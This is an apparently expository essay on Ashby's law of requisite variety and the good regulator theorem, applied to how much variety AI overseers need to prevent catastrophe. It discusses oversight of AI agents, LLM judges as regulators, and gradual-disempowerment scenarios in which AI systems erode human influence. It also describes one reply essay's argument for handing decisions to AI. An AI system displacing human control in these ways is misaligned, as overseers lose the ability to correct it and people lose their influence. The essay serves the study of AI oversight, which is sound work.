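# Coarse safety targets: how much regulatory variety it takes to prevent catastrophe

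## Ashby's law: disturbances, responses and acceptable outcomes

The law of requisite variety is a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roughly, a regulator with only a few distinct responses cannot hold outcomes steady against many distinct disturbances. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the law its usual statement and proof in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book for biologists and psychologists that requires only elementary algebra. Management theorists later took up the law, and people who write about the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) have done so more recently.

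The number of responses a regulator needs depends on how narrow a result it has to secure. Keeping a water bath at exactly 37 °C takes more skill than keeping it from boiling dry. Likewise, getting an AI system to produce one particular result is harder than only ruling out disaster. A coarse target is one that excludes catastrophic outcomes and accepts all others. It should need less regulation than a narrow target, and Ashby's framework lets us ask how much less.

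### Counting variety

Variety is the number of distinguishable members of a set, such as moves, states or outcomes. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's telegraph can order any of nine speeds, so its variety is nine, and the wheel can set any of fifty rudder positions. Variety is usually easier to work with in bits, which are the logarithm to base 2 of the count. Nine speeds are 3.17 bits and fifty rudder positions are 5.64 bits. Together they allow 9 × 50 = 450 combinations, or 3.17 + 5.64 = 8.81 bits.

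The amount of variety depends on which differences an observer chooses to distinguish. In Ashby's example, a searchlight following an aircraft shows a great deal of variety if the observer records its angle to the ground, but none if the observer records its angle to the aircraft, which stays at zero.

### The game

Ashby models regulation as a game between two players, D and R, using a table of outcomes, T. D chooses a row, then R sees that choice and picks a column. The entry where they cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is one that R wants. D stands for the disturbance, meaning whatever would drive outcomes out of the acceptable range if R did nothing. R is the regulator, which may be a person, a machine or an institution. T holds the facts that R has to take for granted, which Ashby calls "the hard external world".

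A single move in this scheme can be as complicated as one likes. For a railway signalman, D's move is the whole pattern of trains that arrives in his section, and his response is a pattern of signals and points. Geography, mechanics and signalling technique make up the table, and the outcome is the way the trains then move through and away.

R has more control over the outcome on some tables than on others. On a three-by-three table where every row contains *a*, *b* and *c*, R can force any of the three. On another of Ashby's tables, with five rows and four columns, R can always get *a* but can never get *c*, because *c* does not appear in the table.

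### The theorem

Very little is true of all tables, so Ashby considers only those in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. On such a table, if R always gives the same reply, every change in D's move changes the outcome. Ashby's theorem is that if such a table has *r* rows (D's moves) and *c* columns (R's moves), and R chooses one reply for each row, there will be at least *r*/*c* distinct outcomes.

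Ashby's illustration has nine rows and three columns. The right-hand column here adds one possible strategy for R.

| D's move | α | β | γ | R's reply and its outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ, giving k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α, giving k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β, giving k |
| 4 | b | b | b | α, giving b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α, giving c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α, giving h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α, giving j |
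| 8 | a | p | j | γ, giving j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ, giving h |

An outcome occurs at most once in each column, so with three columns it occurs at most three times in the table and can serve at most three rows. Nine rows therefore need at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. Ashby presents this proof as a procedure. R marks the *k* in row 1, and has to move to a new column each time to mark *k* again in rows 2 and 3. By row 4, R has used all three columns and has to mark a different outcome.

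Three is only a lower bound, and R cannot reach it on this table. Row 4 gives *b* whatever R does, and *b* occurs in no other row. Row 5 gives only *c* or *q*, which also occur nowhere else. Checking the remaining rows by hand shows that the smallest set of outcomes R can achieve is the five in the right-hand column. The law therefore states a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. A regulator with too few responses is bound to fail, but one with plenty may still fail because no column contains the outcome it needs, because it cannot observe the disturbance, or because it responds too late.

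Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Write V_D, V_R and V_O for the varieties, in bits, of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes:

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

For the nine-by-three table this gives 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, the logarithm of three. With D's variety fixed, only more variety in R lowers the floor. When moves have unequal probabilities, entropy (the average uncertainty, in bits) replaces the count, and the floor becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), where E is the outcome. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991, reprinted from 1958) connects the law with theorem 10 of Claude Shannon's theory of communication. By that theorem, a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel can carry.

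If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, rather than only once, it can cover *k* times as many rows, and the floor drops by log *k* bits. A tortoise's shell works this way, reducing many different blows to much the same negligible effect without any response from the tortoise. Heylighen and Joslyn call this buffering in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web. They add that a popular stronger version of the law, which says a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that survives in a complicated environment of foods and poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

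Ashby writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns arrangements in a rectangular table, much as four objects can form a square and three cannot. No new device or circuit can overturn it. Experiment has a role in filling in the table for a real case. An argument from the law is therefore only as good as its list of disturbances and responses, and its choice of which outcomes to count as different.

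### The target set

Ashby writes η for the set of acceptable outcomes, and R succeeds when every outcome falls within it. The law does not determine which outcomes belong in η, so they must be specified beforehand. For example, we need to know that a cat must stay dry and a fish must stay wet before we can discuss how either should regulate itself.

The narrower η is, the more R must reduce the variety of outcomes. In full steering, η contains a single value, or very few, and R must keep the outcome within η whatever the disturbance. If R can do this for any chosen value, whoever chooses the value has complete control. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the law for this case: "complete control" requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the environment it regulates, and any shortfall appears as variety in the outcome.

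At the other end, η includes every outcome except the catastrophes. If *e* were the only catastrophe in the nine-by-three table, R could avoid it by always answering α, without looking at D's move. But if *b* were the only catastrophe, no strategy could guarantee even this undemanding target, because every outcome in row 4 is *b*.

### From the law to the oversight of AI

Several papers from 2026 cite the law to argue that human overseers are outmatched, or soon will be. The bluntest is by Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a scheme for governing AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) inside companies. The variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, they argue, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. Unaided oversight therefore "fails mathematically, not managerially".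 Their remedy is an engineered gain G, supplied by automated triage, summaries and tiered escalation, and large enough that

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

even at peak load. They would block any deployment that falls short.

This inequality has no term for how tightly the outcome must be controlled. It requires the same variety of the overseer whether the agents have a million ways to format a report or a million ways to empty a bank account. Telukunta and colleagues also offer an entropy version, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O), where O is the oversight system and A is the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the information that A and O share, which never exceeds H(O), so the inequality holds for every overseer, however useless, and doesn't serve their purpose. Their practical advice is much coarser than their formulas, reserving real-time human approval for high-consequence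 actions.

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, set a similar requirement for the supervisory mechanism that permits or vetoes a system's actions, which they call a gate. The gate must distinguish enough classes of behaviour to cover all the diversity the system actually shows. They put that diversity at log₂(1 + MS) bits, for a task space of size M and a capability S between 0 and 1, and present the formula as an assumption that data could overturn. Their requirement also treats harmless and dangerous diversity alike. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law more loosely, to argue that an audit at a single moment cannot be the only oversight of agents that continuously produce new behaviour. The paper describes this step as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and the same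 description fits most of this literature.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, which is effectively a target set. In one of their examples, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. They also make requisite variety one of four conditions for being in control, and hold that the variety a system actually exercises must meet the variety of its environment. Although this condition sounds like full steering, their definition of a goal implies that the variety a system needs should fall as the goal widens.

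Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tried to derive numbers from the theory in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, which treats a language model that grades another model's output as a regulator in Ashby's sense. On one benchmark they tested three such judges, whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more, with and without the source text that the output was supposed to respect. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. This fits Ashby's view that a regulator can respond only to what it can observe. But most of the numerical predictions drawn from the theory failed, and of the 81 claims that Kumar and colleagues wrote down in advance and then tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. The law is a weak guide to magnitudes in a real system, where nobody has filled in the table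 of outcomes.

Ashby himself considered the case of a regulator with too little variety for the disturbances it faces. If R's capacity is fixed, he writes, there is an absolute limit to the regulation it can achieve, however it is rearranged internally, and an economist or an ecologist in that position has to decide what to control and what to let go. He then lists ways in which regulation may still become possible. One is to redefine what counts as acceptable, "a lowering of standards". He calls this "somewhat trivial", though not to be forgotten, and gives it two sentences before moving on to the cases that interest him more, in which the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to have.

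Ashby's dismissal makes sense for organisms. An organism's η is the set of states compatible with its life, so an animal cannot lower that standard and survive. The overseers of AI systems may be able to lower theirs, since the inequalities above require far more than the absence of disaster. The thesis to test is that if overseers give up steering and insist only that no catastrophe happens, the variety they need falls to an amount that people and institutions can supply. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, a target that excludes only catastrophe may still be narrow. An organism's target excludes little besides death, yet by Ashby's account it contains only a few of the possible states. Second, Ashby's D chooses among disturbances already listed as rows in the table, whereas an AI system that adapts to its regulator may find one that nobody listed.

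## The width of the target and the variety it saves

Ashby's theorem gives a minimum number of different outcomes, regardless of R's goal. Once the target set η is fixed, the same counting argument gives the minimum number of replies R needs.

### The bound for a target set

Take a table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, and suppose η contains *m* acceptable outcomes. Each of them appears at most once in any column, so a single reply can give an acceptable result for at most *m* of D's moves. With *n* replies, R can cover at most *n* × *m* moves, and if D has more moves than that, at least one of them has no acceptable answer. R therefore needs at least as many replies as the number of D's moves divided by *m*. In bits:

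$$V_R \ge V_D - V_\eta$$

Ashby's 1958 paper on complex systems gives a numerical example. If disturbances could put 10 bits of variety into the outcome and only 2 bits are tolerable, the regulator R must supply at least 8. This means that with 1,024 possible disturbances and four acceptable outcomes, R needs at least 256 replies. The table below keeps the 1,024 disturbances and varies the number of acceptable outcomes.

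| Acceptable outcomes | Target in bits | Fewest replies that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1 | 512 |
| 4 | 2 | 256 |
| 32 | 5 | 32 |
| 512 | 9 | 2 |
| 1,023 | 9.9986 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 |

Each doubling of the target saves one bit of variety, but the first doublings save the most replies. Accepting two outcomes rather than one reduces the number of replies R needs by 512, while going from 256 acceptable outcomes to 512 reduces it by only two.

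With 1,023 acceptable outcomes, the formula gives a minimum of 0.0014 bits, but R still needs two replies because it cannot have a fraction of one. If the table contains only 1,024 outcomes, every column includes all of them, so if R always gives the same reply, a disturbance will eventually lead to catastrophe. R can give its usual reply to 1,023 of the disturbances, but it must recognise the remaining one and give the other reply.

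Suppose there are as many possible outcomes as disturbances, and η accepts a fraction *f* of them. The regulator then needs at least 1/*f* replies, however many disturbances there are. If it can accept half of all outcomes, it needs at least two replies, whether there are a thousand disturbances or a trillion. This is the best case for coarse targets, because the minimum no longer grows with the complexity of the thing regulated. The inequality that Telukunta and colleagues propose for the overseers of AI agents does not account for this saving.

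A coarse target can still be narrow if there are many separate catastrophes to avoid. The automatic pilot in Ashby's book has to keep yaw, pitch and roll within limits simultaneously, and each added variable shrinks such a target. Suppose each variable has ten possible values, one of them disastrous, and D can threaten any combination. With 20 variables, about 12% of the combinations are free of disaster, and R needs at least nine replies. With 100 variables, about one combination in 38,000 is free of disaster, and R needs at least that many replies, or a little over 15 bits. Full steering of the same 100 variables would take 332 bits. Avoiding disaster therefore takes far less variety, but 38,000 replies is still more than most institutions could keep ready.

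### When one reply serves many disturbances

All these figures assume that a column never repeats an outcome. If outcomes can appear up to *k* times, this bound falls by log *k* bits, just as the floor on outcomes did:

$$V_R \ge V_D - V_\eta - \log_2 k$$

With four acceptable outcomes and *k* = 16, the 1,024 disturbances need at least 16 replies, down from 256. A water bath with a large tank gets such repeats because draughts that would chill a small tank by different amounts barely change the temperature of a large one. The same heater setting therefore works for many of them.

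The electronic edition of Ashby's book prints the corresponding minimum for the variety of outcomes as V_D − log *k* − log V_R. The last "log" is almost certainly a misprint, and the term should be V_R, because V_R is already a logarithm at that point and the entropy version a few lines later subtracts H(R) rather than its logarithm.

Repeated outcomes and a wide target are equivalent. If an observer stops distinguishing the acceptable outcomes and calls them all "fine", the target has only one member, which can appear *k* × *m* times in a column. Under either description, the variety saved depends on how many disturbances one reply can handle.

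That number varies from reply to reply, so dividing by the largest possible value gives only a lower bound. The exact requirement is the size of the smallest set of replies that includes an acceptable one for every disturbance. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits either man and gin suits Mrs B, so two bottles are enough. One bottle would not be, because Mr A and Mrs B have no drink in common. The whisky adds to the butler's variety but does not help him, because none of the guests drinks it.

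Mathematicians know this as the set cover problem. On a small table, anyone can solve it by inspection. Take Ashby's five-by-four table, on which R can always get *a*. Sorted by reply, it shows which of D's moves lead to each outcome:

| R's reply | Moves that give *a* | Moves that give *b* | Moves that give *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 |
| β | 3, 5 | 4 | 1, 2 |
| γ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | none |
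| δ | 1, 3 | 4 | 2, 5 |

If *d* is the only catastrophe, R can answer γ every time, since γ never gives *d*. If *b* is the only catastrophe, no constant reply is safe, because every reply gives *b* against one of D's moves. R needs two replies, for instance γ against the first four moves and α against the fifth. The two targets are equally wide, since each excludes one of the three outcomes in the table, but avoiding *b* takes twice as many replies.

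Steering to *a* every time also takes two replies, γ against the first four moves and β against the fifth, so relaxing the aim from "always *a*" to "never *b*" would save no replies. In Ashby's 1958 table, which has five disturbances and three replies, the number of replies R needs depends on which outcome is catastrophic. If only *c* is, R can always avoid it with the constant reply *r*₂, but if only *d* is, R needs two replies.

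This matters more on a larger table. Suppose that 1,014 of the 1,024 disturbances are harmless if R does nothing, and the other ten are gas leaks in different parts of a building. Closing the main valve stops any of them, so R needs only two replies: do nothing, or close the valve. If the ten leaks were instead ten poisons, each with its own antidote, R would need eleven replies, and would have to identify the poison as well as notice the poisoning. If the poisons could also occur together, it would need many more. One of Ashby's exercises describes an insect facing ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. That makes 1,024 combinations, so the insect needs 1,024 replies if each danger needs its own defence, but only two if one remedy works against all ten.

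These cases have the same target, which excludes only death, but they differ in whether the dangers share a remedy. We can't tell from the width of the target whether a shared remedy exists, so someone has to know the hazards well enough to find one or to show that there is none.

### Dewhurst's objection

If the answer depends so heavily on the table, one may doubt that the law is informative. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the concept "a limited tautology" and denied that it was a generally applicable law. He thought that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contradictory phenomena, and that the concept could lead controller designers to miss options. But he accepted it as one strategy among others for certain control problems.

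Ashby concedes that his law of requisite variety is trite in simple cases. If a press photographer has twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, and all the negatives are to come out alike, the camera needs at least twenty settings. Like many useful impossibility results, this is true by counting, but it still rules out getting the same result from ten settings.

But Ashby didn't always keep to counting. Elsewhere in the same chapter he applies the law to Hitler's control over Germany, concludes that Hitler's power of regulation came to "just 1 man-power", and adds that the future must test whether this is true. Dewhurst's complaint is fair here. The claim is about one particular table, which nobody had filled in, and it seems to leave out the possibility that a single order could settle many matters at once.

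His warning about missed options is also fair against anyone who takes the law to require one response for each disturbance. That reading leaves out the tortoise's shell, the main valve and the wider target. The bound with *k* and η allows for all three, so a crude regulator that succeeds against many disturbances does not contradict it. But the law predicts very little until somebody has worked out *k* and η for the case at hand. Without those values, a defender of the law can explain any crude regulator's success afterwards by saying that *k* must have been large.

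### Large and small disturbances

Scale gives some guidance on where shared replies are likely. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, define the scale of a behaviour as the number of a system's components involved in it. A falling raindrop may take as many bits to describe as a falling rock, but a person can safely ignore only the raindrop. Air molecules strike us constantly, each on its own path, and we respond only when enough of them move together to make a wind. Allen and colleagues argue that larger disturbances call for larger responses, and that a regulator capable of a large response may need only a coarse description of what is happening.

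They also criticize Ashby for treating every state as equally different from every other. I think that is too harsh, since he already allows different disturbances to lead to the same outcome, so a regulator can leave small ones unanswered. They add a reason to expect these repeated outcomes, which is that small disturbances usually leave a large structure in much the same condition.

They also show how a little information can have a large effect. Their example is a Szilárd engine, an imaginary cylinder containing a single atom, from which an operator can extract a fixed amount of work by knowing which half the atom is in. Finding this out takes one bit per cylinder. If *k* cylinders are always in the same state, one bit describes all of them and lets the operator extract *k* times the work with one coordinated push. If the cylinders alternate between left and right, one bit still describes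 them, but a single push works only if the machinery is built to match the alternation. So a coarse description is useful only to a regulator that has an action matching the pattern described.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, turn this into a theorem. They treat two states of the environment as one if the same response from the system will do for both. With a coarse target, all the disturbances that are harmless when left alone therefore count as a single state. They then divide the system into components, pair each component with the part of the environment it must respond to, and measure how much information the system has at each scale *n*, which gives a complexity profile C(*n*).

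If two thermostats are each on or off with equal probability and operate independently, their profile has 2 bits at scale one and none at scale two. If they always switch together, it has 1 bit at each scale. The total is 2 bits in both cases. Under the sum rule, which Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove in general, the profile added up over all scales equals the information in the components taken separately. A system can therefore gain variety at large scales only by losing some at small ones.

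Their version of Ashby's law then requires

$$C_{\text{system}}(n) \ge C_{\text{environment}}(n)$$

at every scale *n*. Like the original, it is a necessary condition and not a sufficient one. An army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings demand and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate.

The theorem helps explain why a crude regulator can do better than a versatile one. One of Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's examples is a hierarchy of seven people. Suppose each person's behaviour alone carries 3 bits. If all seven follow the leader exactly, the group has 3 bits at every scale from one to seven. If they act independently, it has 21 bits at scale one and none at larger scales. The obedient group has a seventh of the variety at scale one, but only it can meet a threat that requires all seven people to act in unison.

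Preventing catastrophe can require small, specific responses as well as large, simple ones. The inequality has to hold at every scale, so fine-scale variety is unnecessary only where small differences need no response. Infection does need a fine-scale response, because a few bacteria are a very small disturbance but multiply if the body leaves them alone. Allen and colleagues point out that organisms defend against infection with skin, general reactions such as inflammation, and immune responses that recognise particular pathogens at the molecular level.

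### Small losses that add up

Small events can also do great harm by accumulating, even if none of them grows. For example, a rule might let users draw 1% of the water remaining in a reservoir each day. No single day's withdrawal is a disaster. But if users draw the full amount allowed and nothing refills the reservoir, about 37% of the water remains after 100 days and less than 1% after 500.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a similar account of gradual loss of control over AI. Minor disruptions weaken a society's resilience until some critical event sets off a catastrophe, and no single system or event is responsible. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) adds that the size of each step can change, because the harm one piece of advice can do depends on how readily the user follows it, and the system's earlier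 answers affect that. A check before launch may correctly show that no single answer could do much damage, but that result may no longer hold once users stop second-guessing the system.

Ashby's framework can handle this if we choose the outcomes differently. He allows a whole sequence of states to count as one outcome, and gives the example of a thirsty organism whose path may lead to relief or to death. The reservoir's target should apply to the whole history of withdrawals, or to the water level, which sums up that history in one number. A rule about the level is still coarse, and the regulator only has to read a gauge. Regulation is much harder when nobody knows what to measure, or when the damage becomes irreversible before the total looks alarming.

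### What decides the outcome inside the target

The variety that a coarse target saves the regulator remains in the outcomes, and something other than the regulator determines which acceptable outcome occurs. With 1,024 disturbances, no repeats and two replies, at least 512 different outcomes will occur. The regulator (R) contributes one of the ten bits, and the disturbance (D) settles the other nine. Ashby observes that if R always makes the same move, D in effect exerts "full control over the outcome".

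Leaving variation within a wide target uncontrolled may not matter when the disturbances come from the weather. The temperature of a water bath with wide limits will wander, but nothing pushes it consistently towards one end. An opponent who chose the disturbances would push the outcome consistently in one direction, and market competition or rivalry between states might do the same without anyone intending it.

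In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future of this kind, which is the hardest case for a coarse target. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems replace most human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms will have less reason to produce what people want. Governments that rely on taxes from AI profits will depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to rentier states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they are funded by income such as oil revenue.

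No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. Each can follow its local goals while civilisation drifts away from what people want, because firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. People also can't rely on one institution to correct another. If a government taxes AI companies and supports the citizens they displace, it repairs some of the economic damage, but those citizens now depend on the government for income, and it no longer depends on them for revenue.

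Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may keep their wealth or even grow richer while their influence over the economy and the state declines. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is rich by the usual measures. A target that excludes mass death and economic collapse rules out the absolute kind, at least if someone acts in time, but allows the relative kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint that could arrive without extinction or collapse. It defines this as people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic way of ever restoring it.

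Overseers could add this endpoint to the list of catastrophes with a small change to the target's wording, but regulation would take much more work because somebody would have to track human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises. They admit that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. It is also unclear where to draw the line, since people delegate decisions all the time for good reasons. Chin and colleagues see humanity's loss of control as, in part, the compounding of such delegations, many of them sensible on their own. If people lost the ability to set goals as well as to achieve them, which Chin and colleagues say would happen in extreme cases, they could not later choose a narrower target.

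Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes how likely this is, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the decline but none that would hold it back. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked organised resistance and conflict. In Ashby's terms, a society contains many regulators besides the official one, and some of them will react. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might notice and coordinate, but they answer that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion. Jedlička gives good reason to expect a less smooth path, but he does not show that resistance would succeed, and he expects the conflict to cause its own disruptions.

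*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply essay, guesses that these scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since humans are selfish and often incompetent, and an AI system with the right aims might decide better. Refusing to hand over could then be a serious mistake. Giving up nine bits out of ten is no loss if whatever settles them does it well. But the argument depends on the AI systems having good aims collectively as well as individually. In a comment on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the original paper's authors says that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might not solve collective action problems in our favour, though he isn't certain. He thinks this depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder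 as everyone becomes smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighbouring states, or they might find more sophisticated ways of threatening each other.

Another question in the reply essay is why people could not deal with these problems as they emerge. This policy is attractive for a regulator with a coarse target, since it can wait to act until the outcome nears the edge. It works if the regulator still has an effective response by then. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how that could fail: as people lose their place in central systems, they have fewer ways to influence those systems. R's variety would then be shrinking during the years when a coarse target did not require it to act.

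## Control without understanding

A regulator also has to know when to use each response. Ashby's inequalities limit how tightly the regulator R can hold the outcome, but they have no term for how well R must understand the system. A coarse target might therefore require less understanding as well as fewer responses.

In the second half of his 1958 paper on complex systems, Ashby argues that a system too complex to understand may still be controllable, because a controller needs only some action that gives an acceptable result. Even when the system is complex, the controller often wants to know something simple, such as whether the patient has recovered or whether profits have gone up. Ashby takes as his model operational research, the practical study of military and industrial operations. He says its practitioners aim for control rather than understanding, collect no more information than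 the job requires, and accept that their solutions will go out of date. He gives the example of bread, which people learned to make by keeping whatever variations worked, without knowing why they worked.

His book describes a regulator that works in much the same way. Its input has only two values, good and bad. While the input is bad, the regulator changes state at random, which disturbs the system connected to it. When the input turns good, the regulator stops changing. The two together can come to rest only in an acceptable state, so they keep changing until they reach one and then stay there, even though the regulator has no information about why that state is acceptable.

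The baker and the random searcher both learn from failures, which works when a failure does as little harm as a bad loaf. A catastrophe may leave no chance to try again, so anyone trying to prevent one has to learn which actions are safe in some other way, such as from theory, near misses or small-scale tests.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to causes. A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Ordinarily, the skin senses cold air and the cow produces more heat before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call error control inferior because it always leaves some variation in the outcome.

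With a coarse target, this leftover variation may not matter. A siphon can stop a tank from overflowing without any information about rainfall, because it only has to start when the water reaches a certain height. Error control works if a small, detectable error comes well before the disaster, so a smoke alarm can help with a fire that starts small but not with an explosion.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

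Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than their paper's title suggests. The title seems to rule out control without understanding, because if every good regulator must be a model of its system, an overseer who can't model an AI system can't regulate it well.

Conant and Ashby write S for the state of the system, R for the regulator's response and Z for the outcome, which S and R together determine. At an airport, S might include the aircraft's positions and fuel levels, and R would be what happens in the control tower. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator observes the state and picks a response, possibly at random. They consider the regulator optimal if it makes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, as small as possible.

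Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same state with a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes with one that leads to *z*₂. It could instead always choose whichever of these outcomes is already more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. All the responses it uses for a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest. This leaves a rule with exactly one response for each state:

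$$h: S \to R$$

Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator. They call it a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

The mapping can give many states the same response. On Ashby's five-by-four table, R can always get *a* with a two-reply strategy. The strategy is optimal because the outcome never varies, but R only has to know whether D's move is the fifth. Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), notes that in some cases a good regulator gives the same response to every state, and he doesn't think it is sensible to call that a model.

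Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the theorem's proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. A regulator that just copied the state to its output could then count as a model of it. He adds that the theorem shows only that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves *as if* it worked out the state and then chose a response, whether or not it does so internally. Artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having a model, though this model need not be one of the regulator's parts.

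Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. In his version, the regulator receives some data and keeps a summary of it, and later information determines which problem it has to solve. He assumes that the regulator acts optimally and that its summary is as small as possible. He also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different beliefs about the system, at least one problem calls for different actions. Under these conditions, the summary must contain everything the data imply about the probability of each state. An earlier step in his repair lets the regulator have imperfect information. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) starts from that step and also allows the outcome to be partly random.

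Wentworth's condition about varied problems helps explain when a coarse target reduces how much an overseer needs to understand. A museum guard who is only asked about fire can forget almost everything about the visitors. If the director might call any night about a theft, a flood or a missing child, the guard has to remember much more. Similarly, an overseer who must prevent whatever catastrophe turns up needs to understand more than one who must prevent a single known catastrophe, even though the aim is still only to avoid disaster.

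### Low entropy is not safety

Low outcome entropy is a poor measure of safety because an outcome can be consistent and still be bad. On the five-by-four table, R can always get *d* by answering β to D's first two moves and α to the other three. If *d* is the catastrophe, this regulator causes it every time, yet its outcome entropy is zero, the best possible score. A regulator that always answers γ never causes *d*. But if D's moves are equally likely, the outcome is *a* four times in five and *b* once, so the entropy is 0.72 bits and the regulator doesn't count as optimal.

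Relabelling the outcomes as "catastrophe" and "anything else" doesn't fix this, because a 1% chance of catastrophe has the same entropy as a 99% chance (0.08 bits).

Earlier in the same paper, Conant and Ashby define success in a way that better suits a coarse target. They specify a set G of good outcomes, which is the same as the target set η. For a hunter shooting at a pheasant, G contains the events in which the shot hits the bird. They then switch to entropy, partly because it works for outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

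When the target is a set of acceptable outcomes, we can still reduce a successful regulator to a mapping from states to responses. Every response it uses for a given state must lead to an acceptable outcome, so it can keep any one of them. Two states can share a response if at least one response is acceptable for both. Widening the target never makes a response unacceptable, so states that could share a response still can, and more states may be able to. A coarse target therefore needs a model no finer than a narrower target inside it would need, and often a much coarser one. The model only has to sort the states into as many classes as there are responses in the smallest set that includes an acceptable response for every state.

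Even so, R can act without understanding only because its designer had already examined the five-by-four table and found that γ never gives *d*.

### Responses, recognition and design

The claim that coarse safety needs little variety can refer to the number of responses, the difficulty of telling when to use each one, or the information needed to design the rule. A coarse target can reduce one of these without reducing the others.

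Suppose a gauge has 1,024 possible readings, and an overseer can only stop a machine or let it run. Each decision then carries at most one bit. If ten of the readings call for a stop and all readings are equally common, each decision carries about 0.08 bits on average.

Specifying the rule can take far more information. Ashby treats design as communication, and suggests imagining the designer describing the machine over the telephone. Each of the 1,024 readings can mean either stop or go, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and picking one takes 1,024 bits. If the designer already knows that exactly ten readings are dangerous, but they follow no pattern, listing them takes about 78 bits. If the readings are in order and everything above some point is dangerous, giving the cut-off is enough and takes about 10 bits.

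These figures depend on which alternatives we count. In one of Ashby's exercises, a penny stamp is made of 15,000 dots, each with ten possible intensities, so choosing every dot takes about 50,000 bits. But if the Queen picks the stamp from three finished designs, she supplies only 1.6 bits. Likewise, a cut-off takes only 10 bits because somebody has already found a quantity that rises with the danger and built a gauge for it, and for many hazards finding that quantity is most of the work.

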